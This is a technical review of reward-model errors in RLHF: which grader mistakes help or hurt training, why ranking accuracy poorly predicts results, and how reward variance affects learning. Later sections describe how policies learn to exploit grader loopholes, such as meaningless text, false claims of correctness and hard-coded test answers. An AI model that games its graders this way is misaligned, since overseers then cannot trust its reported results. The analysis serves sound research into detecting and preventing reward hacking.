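The first kind of error leaves the wrongly scored output below the policy's starting average reward. In the example, a grader might score one of the bad outputs at −0.7 instead of −1. Since the average is about −0.62, the output's advantage is still negative and training still lowers its logit. The advantage stays negative throughout training because the average proxy reward never falls in this model. The error is benign unless the output is the best one, in which case the policy would not learn to produce it.

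Errors on outputs that are very improbable at the start are also benign, at least for a time. Take one policy trained on the proxy reward and another trained on the true reward from the same starting point. Shang and colleagues prove that the probabilities the two give to any set of outputs differ by at most $\epsilon$ up to time $T$, provided that the wrongly scored outputs have a combined starting probability of no more than

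$$\frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

where $\Delta$ is the largest error and $B$ the length of the longest feature vector. This holds even with exact gradients, so it does not depend on the policy failing to sample those outputs.

The guarantee weakens quickly, however. For $\epsilon = 0.01$, $\Delta = 2$ and $B = 1$, the limit is about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ at $T=1$ and about $4 \times 10^{-46}$ at $T=10$. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates the effect of stronger optimisation in an example with five outputs, where a proxy overrates two that are rare and bad. As optimisation gets stronger, the average true reward rises from 0.31 to about 0.67 and then falls to 0.40. The calculation goes directly to the optimal policy for each strength of regularisation, so it leaves out the slow start that protects against such errors under policy gradient. Errors on rare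 outputs can therefore still do harm, although the slow start delays it.

An error helps when it gives a mediocre output a low score, as in the table. The output's true reward must lie between the policy's average and the best reward, and the policy must produce it more often than the best output. Without the error, training would move towards the mediocre output first.

The best-known harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one, so that maximising the proxy reward can lead to reward hacking. The other harmful error is giving a bad output a middling score, above the policy's average but below the best output's score. This is the worked example with the true and proxy rewards exchanged. If the output scored at 0.8 is really worth −1, the flawed grader produces the left-hand half of the table, and an accurate grader would produce the right-hand half.

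Shang and colleagues distinguish this second error from reward hacking because the best output still has the highest proxy reward. The two may be hard to tell apart in practice, because the policy earns a proxy reward of nearly 0.8 and a true reward of about −1 while it is stuck. Developers could learn that a higher reward is available by scoring a fully correct output, the rough test for stalling. They would also have to check the current outputs some other way to find out that the grader is wrong about them.

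Neither of the formal definitions of hackability captures these effects. Under Skalse and colleagues' definition, the helpful error in the example makes the reward hackable. A policy that always gives the mediocre output has a lower proxy reward (−1) than one that gives the best output 1% of the time and bad outputs otherwise (−0.98), but a far higher true reward. Under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition, which covers only optimal policies, neither the helpful low score nor the harmful middling score makes the reward hackable, because the optimal policy in each case is to give the best output every time. The definition doesn't cover whether training reaches that policy in a reasonable time.

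### How large the delay can be

Shang and colleagues' main theorem compares the time needed with and without the beneficial error. It assumes orthonormal features, one best output, one mediocre output with a positive reward, and a set of bad outputs that all have the same reward of zero or less. Let $p$ be the best output's starting probability, and let $t$ be the time until the average true reward comes within $\epsilon$ of the maximum, where $\epsilon$ is smaller than the gap between the best and mediocre rewards. Then

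$$t_{\text{correct}} \geq c_1\, p^{-14/13}, \qquad t_{\text{low score}} \leq c_2\, p^{-1}$$

In the second case, the grader gives the mediocre output the same score as the bad ones. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ depend mainly on the rewards and on $\epsilon$. Since $p^{-14/13}$ grows faster than $p^{-1}$ as $p$ shrinks, the difference between the two times grows without bound as the best output becomes rarer.

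The two exponents come from how the best output's probability changes early in training. With correct scores, this probability keeps falling until the policy is almost entirely concentrated on the mediocre output. By then the probability is at most a constant times $p^{14/13}$, so the time needed to escape is at least proportional to $p^{-14/13}$. With the low score, only the best output has a positive advantage. Its probability never drops below $p$, so the time needed is at most proportional to $1/p$.

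The theorem proves that the delay has no upper limit, but it gives a poor estimate of the delay in any particular case. The ratio of the two bounds grows only as $p^{-1/13}$, so the best output must become $10^{13}$ times rarer for the ratio to increase tenfold. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1 and $\epsilon = 0.1$, the constants are about 0.0002 and 200, so the lower bound for correct scores exceeds the upper bound for the low score only if $p$ is below about $10^{-78}$. For the same rewards, the theorem also requires the best output to start with a probability below about one in a million and the mediocre one with a probability above 90%. The example with 81 outputs doesn't meet these conditions.

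The effect is much more general than the proof. Shang and colleagues simulated five outputs with the same three reward levels, giving the mediocre output an initial probability of 50% and the best output 5%, 10% or 15%. With correct scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output, in line with the theorem, and took longer to reach the best output when that output was initially rarer. When the mediocre output received the low score instead, the policy moved directly to the best output.

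These results also show that reward variance, a common diagnostic, can miss a later delay if it is measured only before training. Earlier work had shown that training is slow when the rewards of the policy's outputs hardly vary. In the example with 81 outputs, the initial variance is 0.54 with correct scores and only 0.04 with the wrong score, which would seem to favour the accurate grader. But as the policy concentrates on the mediocre output, the variance under correct scores also falls to about 0.04 by time 55. Shang and colleagues point out that this later fall causes the delay.

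### When good and mediocre outputs are alike

If features are orthonormal, learning to produce one output does not change the logit of any other. This is unrealistic for language. A program with one bug shares most of its text with the corrected program, so training that makes one more likely will probably make the other more likely too.

In the worked example, suppose the features of the best and mediocre outputs still have length 1 but now have an inner product of $c$. With correct scores, the total push on the best output at the start becomes

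$$0.0162 + 0.284\,c$$

At $c = 0.5$ the push is 0.158, about ten times what it was, and almost all of it is spillover from the mediocre output. Even a modest similarity, with $c$ above about 0.14, makes the best output gain probability at the start instead of losing it. At $c = -0.5$ the push is −0.126, and the best output loses probability much faster than before.

Shang and colleagues prove results for both directions. If the inner product is negative, the lower bound on the delay grows even faster as the best output becomes rarer. For some starting policies, the average true reward never exceeds the mediocre output's reward, even though some parameter values would give the best output a probability arbitrarily close to 1.

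If the inner product is positive, the low score can harm training. The proof covers cases where the best output has a longer feature vector than the mediocre one and the inner product lies between the squares of the two lengths. In these cases, the time needed with correct scores is at most proportional to $1/p$, the same dependence on $p$ as the low score achieved with orthonormal features. If the two outputs are similar enough, giving the mediocre one a low score stops the policy from ever reaching near-optimal true reward, because pushing down the mediocre output also pushes down the best one.

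A simulation in which the best output started at 5% probability and the mediocre one at 50% agreed with this. The policy stalled when the features were at right angles, stalled for longer when their inner product was negative, and reached the best output without much delay when it was positive. A developer therefore can't use the rewards and probabilities alone to predict whether a low score for a mediocre output will help. That also depends on whether the mediocre output is a step towards the best one or a different kind of answer.

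### Sampled outputs and penalties

Actual training estimates the gradient from a few sampled outputs. When Shang and colleagues repeated their simulation with one sampled output per step, the policy was again drawn toward the mediocre output. Sampling alone can also cause this problem. *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies* (2021) notes that policy gradient updates are noisy enough that a policy can concentrate on suboptimal choices by chance.

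In those simulations, however, the best output had a starting probability of at least 5%. When it is much rarer, sampling removes most of the benefit of the low score. In the example with 81 outputs, the low score makes every output except the best one worth −1, so the reward is sparse and about 92% of GRPO's groups of eight give no signal at the start. If the best output had a probability of one in a million, as the theorem requires, it would appear in about one group in 125,000. The low score's theoretical advantage is therefore largest when a real run is least likely to sample the best output.

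GRPO also reinforces rare successes more strongly than the model does. In a correctly scored group with seven mediocre outputs and one best output, the best output's reward is only 0.175 above the group average, but its advantage is 2.65. This should help the policy leave the mediocre output faster than the model predicts, if the policy still samples the best one. In the example, only about one group in 700 would contain the best output by time 55.

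Mei and Osband note that entropy regularisation, which favours varied outputs, avoids the slow escape but makes training converge to a biased optimum. A KL penalty, which discourages moving away from the original model, has a similar bias. The policy that maximises the penalised objective gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.1$ and correct scores, the optimal policy in the example gives the best output 27% of the time and the mediocre one 73%, for an average true reward of 0.85. If the grader scores the mediocre output at −1, the optimal policy gives the best output almost every time. With the penalty, the error therefore improves the optimal policy as well as reducing the time needed to reach it.

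### Many prompts and neural networks

When training uses a single prompt, the low score for a mediocre output affects only the answers to that prompt. But a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so an update for one also changes its answers to others. For example, a short answer without explanation might be mediocre for one question and ideal for another. If the grader gives it a low score on the first question, the model may also give such answers less often on the second. Shang and colleagues leave these interactions to future work.

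Mei and Osband propose keeping the reward accurate and changing the update so that it gives little weight to rare outputs with negative advantages. In the limiting version, the update ignores every output with a below-average reward. They prove that this removes the trap near a mediocre output when each output has a separate logit. But when parameters are shared, the limiting version can do worse than ordinary policy gradient. They construct a case with two situations and one shared parameter, in which the same action earns 10 in one situation and −100 in the other. Ordinary policy gradient learns to avoid the action, for an average reward of 0. The limiting version settles on taking it one time in eleven, for an average reward of about −4.

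Some evidence suggests that neural networks are also slow to leave a bad policy. Mei and Osband trained a small network to give the same wrong digit for every image of a handwritten number, for between 1 and 10,000 steps. They then rewarded correct answers for another 10,000 steps. With ordinary policy gradient, the final error rate was higher the longer the network had trained on the wrong digit. With their modified update, it stayed about the same. Every wrong answer earned zero reward, so the experiment tested how slowly the network leaves a bad policy, but not whether it is initially drawn to a mediocre output.

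Shang and colleagues looked for the predicted effects in language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters. In some of their experiments with two instructions, policies that earned half a point for each instruction learned only the easier one. A measure of reward-model accuracy that discounts errors on low-scoring outputs usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, though the correlation stayed below 0.4. The categories therefore apply partly to real training, but they leave much of the difference between reward models unexplained.

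## Choosing a reward model: why accuracy is a weak guide

Developers who use RLHF have to choose a reward model from several they have trained or from the many public ones. A full training run with each candidate is expensive, so they usually compare candidates by ranking accuracy, the share of preference examples in which the reward model scores the preferred output highest.

### Ranking accuracy and RewardBench 2

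Each example consists of a prompt $x$, a preferred output $y^+$ and $K$ rejected outputs $y_1^-,\dots,y_K^-$. Over a set $S$ of such examples, the ranking accuracy of a reward model $r$ is

$$\mathrm{Acc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < r(x,y^+)\Big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Random scores would get 50% with one rejected output and 25% with three. Shang and colleagues explain why the measure is so popular: it needs only people's preferences between outputs, not the true rewards.

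*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of this kind with 1,865 prompts. About 70% are unpublished questions that people had asked chatbots, so the benchmark doesn't reuse prompts from the tests that developers run on finished models. In five of its six domains (factuality, precise instructions, mathematics, safety and keeping to the question), the reward model must pick the one correct output out of four.

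The sixth domain, Ties, has prompts with several right answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. Grading also depends on the size of the gaps between scores. If a reward model gives "red" 2, "green" 0.5 and "brown" 0, it ranks the answers correctly, but the gap between the two correct answers is three times the gap between "green" and the wrong answer. Training on those scores would mainly teach the policy to say "red".

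Reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on its predecessor, and the best model in the 2025 paper scored 84.1. Researchers still use RewardBench 2. For example, *EnGRICH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its new reward models on seven benchmarks, including RewardBench 2.

### The argument for picking the top scorer

Picking the reward model with the highest benchmark score makes sense if three premises are true:

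1. A reward model that ranks the benchmark's outputs well also ranks the policy's outputs well.
2. The better a reward model ranks the policy's outputs, the more training against it raises the true reward.
3. The best reward model is the same for every policy and every training method.

Accuracy is a fairly good guide to choosing a reward model for best-of-$n$ selection. The method uses only the order of the scores, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose among 16 outputs from a language model with 8 billion parameters. The reward models' average results across seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Malik and colleagues used a fairly weak language model because stronger ones gave so many correct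 outputs that the choice mattered less.

Even for best-of-$n$, the benchmark has to suit the task. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow the preferences of individual users. The rank correlation between its scores and best-of-$n$ results was only 0.26, compared with 0.09 for two older benchmarks with the same purpose.

### What happened after reinforcement learning

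Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) made an early challenge to the argument in *The Accuracy Paradox in RLHF*. They used PPO to train small T5 language models to answer factual questions, with reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. They varied accuracy by training the reward models for different numbers of steps. Moderately accurate reward models produced the best policies, and this held for three sizes of T5.

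This evidence is weak by itself. The most accurate reward model for factuality was right 77% of the time, and the independent model that graded the final policies was right 77.8% of the time, so the grader was hardly more accurate than that reward model. Chen and colleagues suggest that moderate accuracy prevents overfitting, but they don't test that explanation. The best reward models' scores varied more than those of the most accurate ones for relevance and completeness, but less for factuality, so no single pattern explains the results. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that they used only one dataset and one reward-model architecture.

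In a larger comparison, Malik and colleagues trained the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, with PPO against each of 17 reward models and averaged its scores on nine tests. The policy averaged 54.1 before PPO.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built from the policy's own family, with similar prompts | 9 | 49.8 to 68.5 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| The same, but trained on reversed preferences | 3 | 6.1 to 41.4 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
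| Built from the policy's own family, with different prompts | 2 | 65.8 to 67.1 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.5 to 72.6 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

The benchmark identified the reward models that Malik and colleagues had deliberately spoiled. It was no use for choosing among the nine in the first row, where the lowest scorer led to a slightly better policy (60.2) than the highest scorer (59.8). The reward model with the highest overall score, 72.6, improved the policy by only 0.4 points. Without the three spoiled models, the correlation between benchmark score and final result is about −0.7, mostly because the three Llama-based reward models have the highest scores and the poorest results, although they were the best for best-of-$n$.

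The mismatch that led to these poor results seems small, since Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 Instruct started from the same base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour text from their own model family, but they did not establish that this preference causes the poor results. Lowering the KL penalty didn't close the gap. Using a different benchmark wouldn't have helped either, because the Llama-based reward models were also at or near the top of three other benchmarks.

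The similar results in the first row may partly reflect how Malik and colleagues measured them. They report each policy at its best checkpoint, which hides any difference in how soon over-optimisation begins or how bad it gets. *R-Align* (2026) followed whole training runs and found very different results for two reward models with similar accuracy on three benchmarks, including RewardBench 2. Both models write out their reasoning before judging. The proxy reward rose steadily with both, but the performance of an 8-billion-parameter policy kept improving with one and collapsed with the other.

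One possible reason is that accuracy doesn't distinguish sound judgements from correct guesses. Li and colleagues point out that a reward model choosing between only two outputs often picks the right one even though its written critique is unreliable. A model that guesses in this way is less likely to be right on new outputs than one that judges soundly.

### High accuracy with a bad optimum

A reward model can also have very few errors and still lead to a terrible policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure the harm by regret, the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the one that training produces.

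Suppose a prompt has 10,000 possible outputs, and the reward model ranks them perfectly except that it puts the worst one first. Only one random pair in 5,000 contains that output, so the accuracy is 99.98%. But the policy that maximises the proxy reward gives the worst output every time, which is the highest regret possible. A policy that almost never produces this output at the start may take a long time to find it, as the earlier analysis of rare outputs showed, but we can't tell from accuracy on random pairs whether it will.

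### Benchmark outputs and the policy's outputs

Razin and colleagues trained five reward models for the same policy, a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters, to test how well accuracy carries over from one set of outputs to another. They varied the share of training prompts whose preference pairs came from the policy itself rather than from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' outputs. ArmoRM, a strong public reward model, supplied the gold reward and labelled all the pairs.

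| Share of pairs from the policy | 100% | 75% | 50% | 25% | 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on the policy's outputs | 66.0% | 65.6% | 64.0% | 61.6% | 58.7% |
| Accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs | 63.0% | 73.2% | 75.8% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Reward variance | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.31 |

A benchmark made of other models' outputs would have ranked the last reward model highest, although it was the least accurate on the outputs it would grade in training. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind were poor at improving the policy and tended to cause reward hacking. The first premise is therefore unreliable even at the start of training, and it becomes less reliable as training continues because the policy's outputs keep changing.

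### The same ranking with a different spread

The last row of the table gives a property that ranking accuracy leaves out. Reward variance is the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to the policy's outputs for a prompt:

$$\operatorname{Var}_{y\sim\pi}[r(x,y)] = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - \mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi}[r(x,y')]\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is high if the outputs that the policy often produces get very different scores, and low if they get nearly the same score.

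Suppose a policy answers a prompt well half the time and dully the other half, and almost never writes gibberish. Two reward models rank the three kinds of answer correctly and use the same range of scores:

| Answer | Policy's probability | Wide model | Narrow model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 50% | 1 | 1 |
| Dull | 50% | 0 | 0.9 |
| Gibberish | almost 0% | −1 | −1 |
| Reward variance | | 0.25 | 0.0025 |

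Both models are 100% accurate, and best-of-$n$ would return the same answers with either. But policy gradient training depends on the size of the advantages, which are ±0.5 with the wide model and ±0.05 with the narrow one. In the simplified policy model with orthonormal features, the probability of a good answer rises from 50% to 90% in about 7 units of time with the wide model and 66 with the narrow one.

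With a KL penalty, the narrow model also leads to a worse final policy. At $\beta = 0.1$, the policy that maximises the penalised objective gives the good answer more than 99.9% of the time under the wide model, but only 73% of the time under the narrow one. The narrow model's reward gap of 0.1 between good and dull answers is too small to outweigh the penalty for moving further from the reference policy.

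Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training in general. For any language model that produces its text token by token through a softmax, the time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least

$$t \geq c \cdot \big(\text{average reward variance at the start}\big)^{-1/3}$$

The constant $c$ depends on the size of the increase, the KL penalty, the output length and the network. The bound applies to both the true reward and the proxy reward, and it doesn't depend on accuracy. The proof shows that when the variance is low, the higher derivatives of the objective are small too, so a gradient that starts small can't grow quickly.

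Razin and colleagues also prove that, for any starting policy with a separate logit for each output, some perfectly accurate reward model makes training arbitrarily slow, and another that gets almost every pair wrong makes it fast. The second reward model gives a high score to one good output and low scores to all the others, in the wrong order. With 10,000 outputs, its accuracy would be at most 0.02%, yet training would soon raise the true reward, provided the policy produces the good output often enough. At almost every level of accuracy, some reward models make training slow and others make it fast. Razin and colleagues still consider accuracy desirable, because accurate reward models are usually harder to hack.

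### How much reward variance predicts

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues added a sixth reward model to the five in the table. It was a copy of the gold reward with all scores multiplied by 0.001 on half of the prompts, so it had perfect accuracy but a variance of only 0.11. They put the reward models on a common overall scale, then trained the policy with RLOO. The perfectly accurate model raised the gold reward much more slowly than the less accurate ones. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the less accurate models even worked better than training on the gold reward itself. With longer training, the gains from the less accurate models levelled off sooner, and the gold reward sometimes fell.

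Across the six reward models, the correlation between variance and the gain in gold reward after one epoch was 0.83. The correlation with that gain was −0.28 for accuracy on the policy's outputs and −0.51 for accuracy on UltraFeedback outputs. A simple average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94.

These figures depend heavily on the choice of reward models. Razin and colleagues built the sixth one to be accurate but slow to improve the policy, which lowers the correlations for accuracy. When they repeated the experiment with a policy of 1 billion parameters, the correlation for variance fell to 0.41, although the combined measure still reached 0.89. In another version, they first trained the policy on the same data as the reward models. The five ordinary reward models then had similar variances, and the correlations dropped to 0.26 for variance and 0.29 for the combined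 measure. Variance therefore helps identify a reward model that hardly separates the policy's outputs, but it is much less useful for choosing among reward models that all separate them well.

High variance can also come from wrong scores. In a second experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy. Training against it raised the proxy reward the most in nearly every case, but it was the least accurate on the policies' outputs and never led to the largest gain in gold reward.

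### Different policies need different reward models

Variance depends on what the policy produces, so the same reward model can work well for one policy and be almost useless for another. Razin and colleagues prove this with two reward models that each give a high score to a different good output and the same low score to everything else. A policy that sometimes produces the first model's high-scoring output but almost never produces the second's will learn quickly from the first model and arbitrarily slowly from the second.

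The experiment with public reward models shows a milder version of this. RM-Tulu-V2-8B scored 74.5 on the original RewardBench, well below the leader's 90.9. With a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that the researchers had fine-tuned themselves, it gave the largest gain in gold reward of the four reward models, 0.32 against about 0.28 for the others. With Meta's own instruction-tuned version of the same model, its gain was narrowly the smallest, at 0.097 against 0.124 for the best.

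The training method matters too. When Razin and colleagues repeated the comparison with GRPO, RM-Tulu-V2-8B lost its lead on the fine-tuned Llama model, and the differences between the four reward models were within the variation between runs. So the third premise fails across both policies and training methods, although the differences in these experiments were often small.

### Does GRPO remove the effect of low variance?

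GRPO seems to solve the problem by dividing by each group's standard deviation. In the example of good and dull answers, a group with four of each would have advantages of +1 and −1 under both the wide and the narrow model. Multiplying all scores for a prompt by 0.001 also leaves the advantages unchanged, because it shrinks the standard deviation by the same factor. By this arithmetic, the sixth reward model would give GRPO the same advantages as the gold reward, but Razin and colleagues did not test this directly by running GRPO with that reward model.

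The division helps only if the outputs in a group differ in reward and those differences are meaningful. When a reward model favours an output that the policy almost never produces, the outputs in nearly every group have equal scores, so there is no difference for the division to enlarge.

Small differences in reward may also be noise. Suppose two outputs are equally good, but the reward model happens to score one 0.01 higher. RLOO gives them advantages of ±0.01, while GRPO gives them ±1, as if one were clearly better. Razin and colleagues raise a similar concern about multiplying the rewards by a constant, and found in preliminary experiments that doing so did not change their results. GRPO's division is more precise than multiplying by a constant because it scales each group separately, but it amplifies noise in the same way.

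Some versions of GRPO, such as the one Li and colleagues use, subtract the group's mean reward but don't divide by the standard deviation. Developers who do divide should worry less about low variance itself than about whether small differences in score reflect real differences in quality.

### Harm-aware accuracy

Ranking accuracy counts every wrongly ordered example as equally bad. Shang and colleagues, having shown that some reward errors are harmless or even helpful, proposed a version that excuses errors among low-scoring outputs. Let $\bar V(x)$ be the average proxy reward of the starting policy's outputs for prompt $x$, estimated from samples. Harm-aware accuracy is

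$$\mathrm{HAcc}(r) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{S} \mathbb{1}\Big[\max_k r(x,y_k^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\}\Big]$$

An example now counts as correct if the preferred output has the highest score, or if all the rejected outputs score below the policy's average.

Suppose the preferred output scores 0.2, the rejected one 0.4, and the policy's average is 0.6. Under ordinary accuracy this is an error, because the rejected output scores higher than the preferred one. Under harm-aware accuracy it is correct, because the rejected output scores below the policy's average. Both outputs have a negative advantage, so training generally makes both less likely. If the rejected output scored 0.7, training would reinforce it, and the example would be an error under both measures.

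The measure is lenient because it doesn't penalize a reward model for discouraging preferred outputs. In the example, training also discourages the preferred output, which is a loss if that output is the best one available. A reward model could even reach 100% by scoring every output in the test set below the policy's average. This could easily happen if the policy is much better than the models that wrote the test outputs.

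Shang and colleagues tested the measure on four language models with 1 to 3 billion parameters from the Llama, OLMo and Qwen families. They trained each one with RLOO on UltraFeedback prompts against each of 13 reward models, chosen to cover a wide range of RewardBench 2 scores, and repeated each combination three times. ArmoRM again supplied the gold reward. They then checked how well each kind of accuracy predicted which reward models would raise the gold reward most.

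Harm-aware accuracy usually had a higher rank correlation with the gain in gold reward than ordinary accuracy did. Choosing the reward model with the highest harm-aware accuracy also usually gave up a smaller percentage of the best possible gain than choosing by ordinary accuracy. If the best reward model would have raised the gold reward by 0.30 and the chosen one raised it by 0.24, the choice gave up 20%. The same trends appeared with another dataset, with another gold reward model, and when a GPT model judged the policies' outputs.

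But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. With only 13 reward models, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.56 to be significant at the 5% level, so none of these would be significant by itself. The repeated improvement over ordinary accuracy is better supported than the usefulness of either measure. Shang and colleagues also tried giving less weight to examples whose outputs the policy would rarely produce, but this did not help consistently.

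Accuracy on RewardBench 2 was much less predictive than accuracy on examples from the training prompts. Shang and colleagues suggest that benchmarks lack many of the relevant prompts and outputs, and that rankings may contain too little information in any case. A ranking shows which of two outputs is better but not by how much, and the effect of an error depends on that difference.

### What a selection test would have to measure

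A benchmark score is still useful for ruling out bad reward models. Malik and colleagues describe high accuracy as necessary but not sufficient for good RLHF results. They advise developers to train their own reward model using the method behind a top-scoring one, with a base model and prompts that match their policy, instead of using the top-scoring model itself.

To choose among the remaining candidates, developers need to test them on the training prompts, with outputs from the policy they will train. Razin and colleagues used 500 prompts with 10 outputs each, which is a small test compared with a training run. With gold scores for the same outputs, developers can check how often the reward model ranks them correctly, how far apart it scores them, and whether the outputs it scores above average are good. For GRPO, they should also check whether the ranking is still correct when the scores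 are close.

A test at the start of training can't cover outputs that the policy will produce only later. Best-of-$n$ sampling gives a partial preview using little compute. If the gold reward falls as $n$ grows, the reward model is probably overrating some outputs that training would also favour. However, best-of-$n$ stays fairly close to the original policy, so it can miss later problems. Accuracy doesn't determine how easily a policy can exploit the remaining errors, and policies can exploit a more accurate verifier more often than a less accurate one. The most direct test is a short training run with each of the last few candidates, using the intended algorithm and KL penalty. Developers should track the gold reward throughout and continue long enough to see whether it falls, because the reward model that gives the fastest start may also be the first to cause over-optimisation.

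## Which flaws in a grader a model learns to exploit

A grader may accept many kinds of wrong answer, but a policy usually learns to exploit only a few of them. Training can reinforce a wrong answer only if the policy produces it and the grader accepts it, so grader errors on very improbable outputs do little harm at first.

Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply the two rates to get a quantity they call exposure. If the policy generates $N$ outputs per training step, a share $p$ of them follow some pattern, and the grader wrongly accepts a share $f$ of those, then

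$$\text{exposure} = N \cdot p \cdot f$$

This is the average number of outputs with the pattern that the grader wrongly rewards per step at the start of training. Here $f$ is the grader's false-positive rate for that pattern alone, which can be far higher than its rate over all wrong outputs.

Suppose training uses 256 outputs per step and the grader has two flaws:

| Pattern | Share of outputs | Share accepted | Exposure |
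|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 4% | 20% | 2.05 |
| Rare | 0.3% | 90% | 0.69 |

Training would reward the frequent pattern about three times as often as the rare one. At these rates, the frequent pattern would receive 400 rewards in about 195 steps, and the rare one in about 580. A developer who tested only the grader, however, would worry more about the rare pattern.

### Predicting the first exploit

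Lyu and colleagues tested whether exposure predicts what a policy exploits by training a 1.5-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems with GRPO. The only reward was the verdict of a judge that compared each answer with a reference. They looked for 14 patterns of answers that contained no real mathematics, such as random text or unsupported claims to be correct.

The original policy produced these patterns only 19 times in 174,760 outputs, too rarely for training to reinforce any of them. The researchers therefore added them before reinforcement learning by fine-tuning the policy on 2,000 of its own correct answers, with 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of these replaced by examples of each pattern. They made three versions of the policy and changed each pattern's percentage from one version to the next. This separated how often the policy produced a pattern from how readily a judge accepted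 it.

Before training, the researchers measured each pattern's false-positive rate and production rate, whose product is its exposure. They then trained for 300 steps, with 256 outputs per step. They counted a pattern as exploited once wrongly accepted answers of that kind had risen by at least 5 percentage points in two consecutive evaluations. Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs, which used seven judges. The first pattern exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, the highest false-positive rate in only 6, and the highest production rate in 2. In five of the 12, it did not have the highest value of either rate.

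Exposure also helped predict whether and when exploitation would begin. In the runs with the first four judges, models exploited no pattern with an exposure below 1.92. This threshold correctly predicted whether exploitation would occur in 8 of 9 runs with the other three judges. Exploitation began at a step roughly equal to 281 divided by the exposure. The fitted curve puts the start of exploitation at about step 134 for the frequent pattern in the table, and after the end of a 300-step run for the rare one.

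Six further runs tested exposure, the product of the two rates, more directly. Each used a policy with two planted patterns, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was either less frequent or accepted less often by the judge. In all six runs, the policy exploited the pattern with higher exposure first. In four of them, that pattern was 3.6 to 5.6 times as frequent as the other, although the judge accepted it less often. In the other two, it was less frequent, but the judge accepted it three times as often.

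Fixing one flaw did not protect the judge for long. In four runs, Lyu and colleagues added a rule that rejected one pattern. Blocking the pattern that the judge accepted most often did not change which pattern the policy exploited first. When they instead blocked the pattern that the policy had exploited in the original run, it exploited another one only 10 or 20 steps later than in that run.

However, exposure predicts only which exploit the model learns first. Once that pattern fills most of each group, its accepted outputs no longer score much above the group average, and a pattern that the judge accepts more often can overtake it. In three of the two-pattern runs, a pattern with a starting exposure between 0.89 and 1.46 had replaced the first exploit by the end.

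The evidence is also narrow, since it comes from one small policy and integer-answer mathematics, and the 12 main runs with exploitation started from only three fine-tuned policies. The planted answers made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs and 3% to 3.8% in the two-pattern runs. The experiments therefore show which of several available flaws a policy exploits first, but not how often such patterns arise naturally. A larger policy might also find patterns outside the 14.

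Experiments on code suggest that exposure, which counts the rewards a pattern collects, is not the only factor. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) recorded 325 training runs in which the policy could pass by exploiting a known loophole. Policies that hacked more often at the start sometimes took longer to reach the point where half their outputs were hacks. In one setting, faulty programs that happened to pass the visible tests were fairly common at first and programs that hard-coded the expected answers were much rarer, but the hard-coded programs eventually dominated. A likely reason is that hard-coding works the same way on many problems, so rewarding it on one makes it more probable on others, whereas ordinary bugs differ from problem to problem.

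### The more accurate of two judges

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, fine-tuned a small reasoning model to check mathematical answers and tested it on answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. Fine-tuning raised the share of correct answers that the model accepted from 49% to 62%, and the share of accepted answers that were correct from 68% to 73%.

They then trained policies using each version to recheck answers that the rules had rejected. With the fine-tuned version, the training reward rose sharply after about 450 steps while the gold reward, from GPT-4o, fell. The policy had learned to output single symbols or meaningless text. This did not happen with the original version, and the best policy trained with it averaged 57.3 on six mathematics tests, against 55.6 with the fine-tuned one.

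Lyu and colleagues repeated the comparison with their planted patterns. On the policy's ordinary answers, accuracy averaged over correct and wrong answers was 0.979 for the fine-tuned judge and 0.933 for the original. On hard prompts, policies exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in only one. The fine-tuned judge accepted two of the patterns on 63% and 61% of problems, while the original accepted them on 13% and 37%. The accuracy test could not detect this because ordinary answers almost never contain these patterns.

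The original judge was still vulnerable. Huang and colleagues had also found that it accepted many empty answers, and suggested that their policies were too weak to exploit it. Exposure gives a more specific explanation. In the runs with planted patterns, the judge's highest exposure passed 1.92 only in the run where the policy exploited it.

The judge xVerify, which gives a verdict without writing out any reasoning, was much harder to fool. Each planted pattern succeeded on at most 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited the judge. Huang and colleagues trained against a larger version and also found no reward hacking. They suggest that written reasoning gives misleading text more chances to influence the verdict.

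### Why exploitation occurred only on hard prompts

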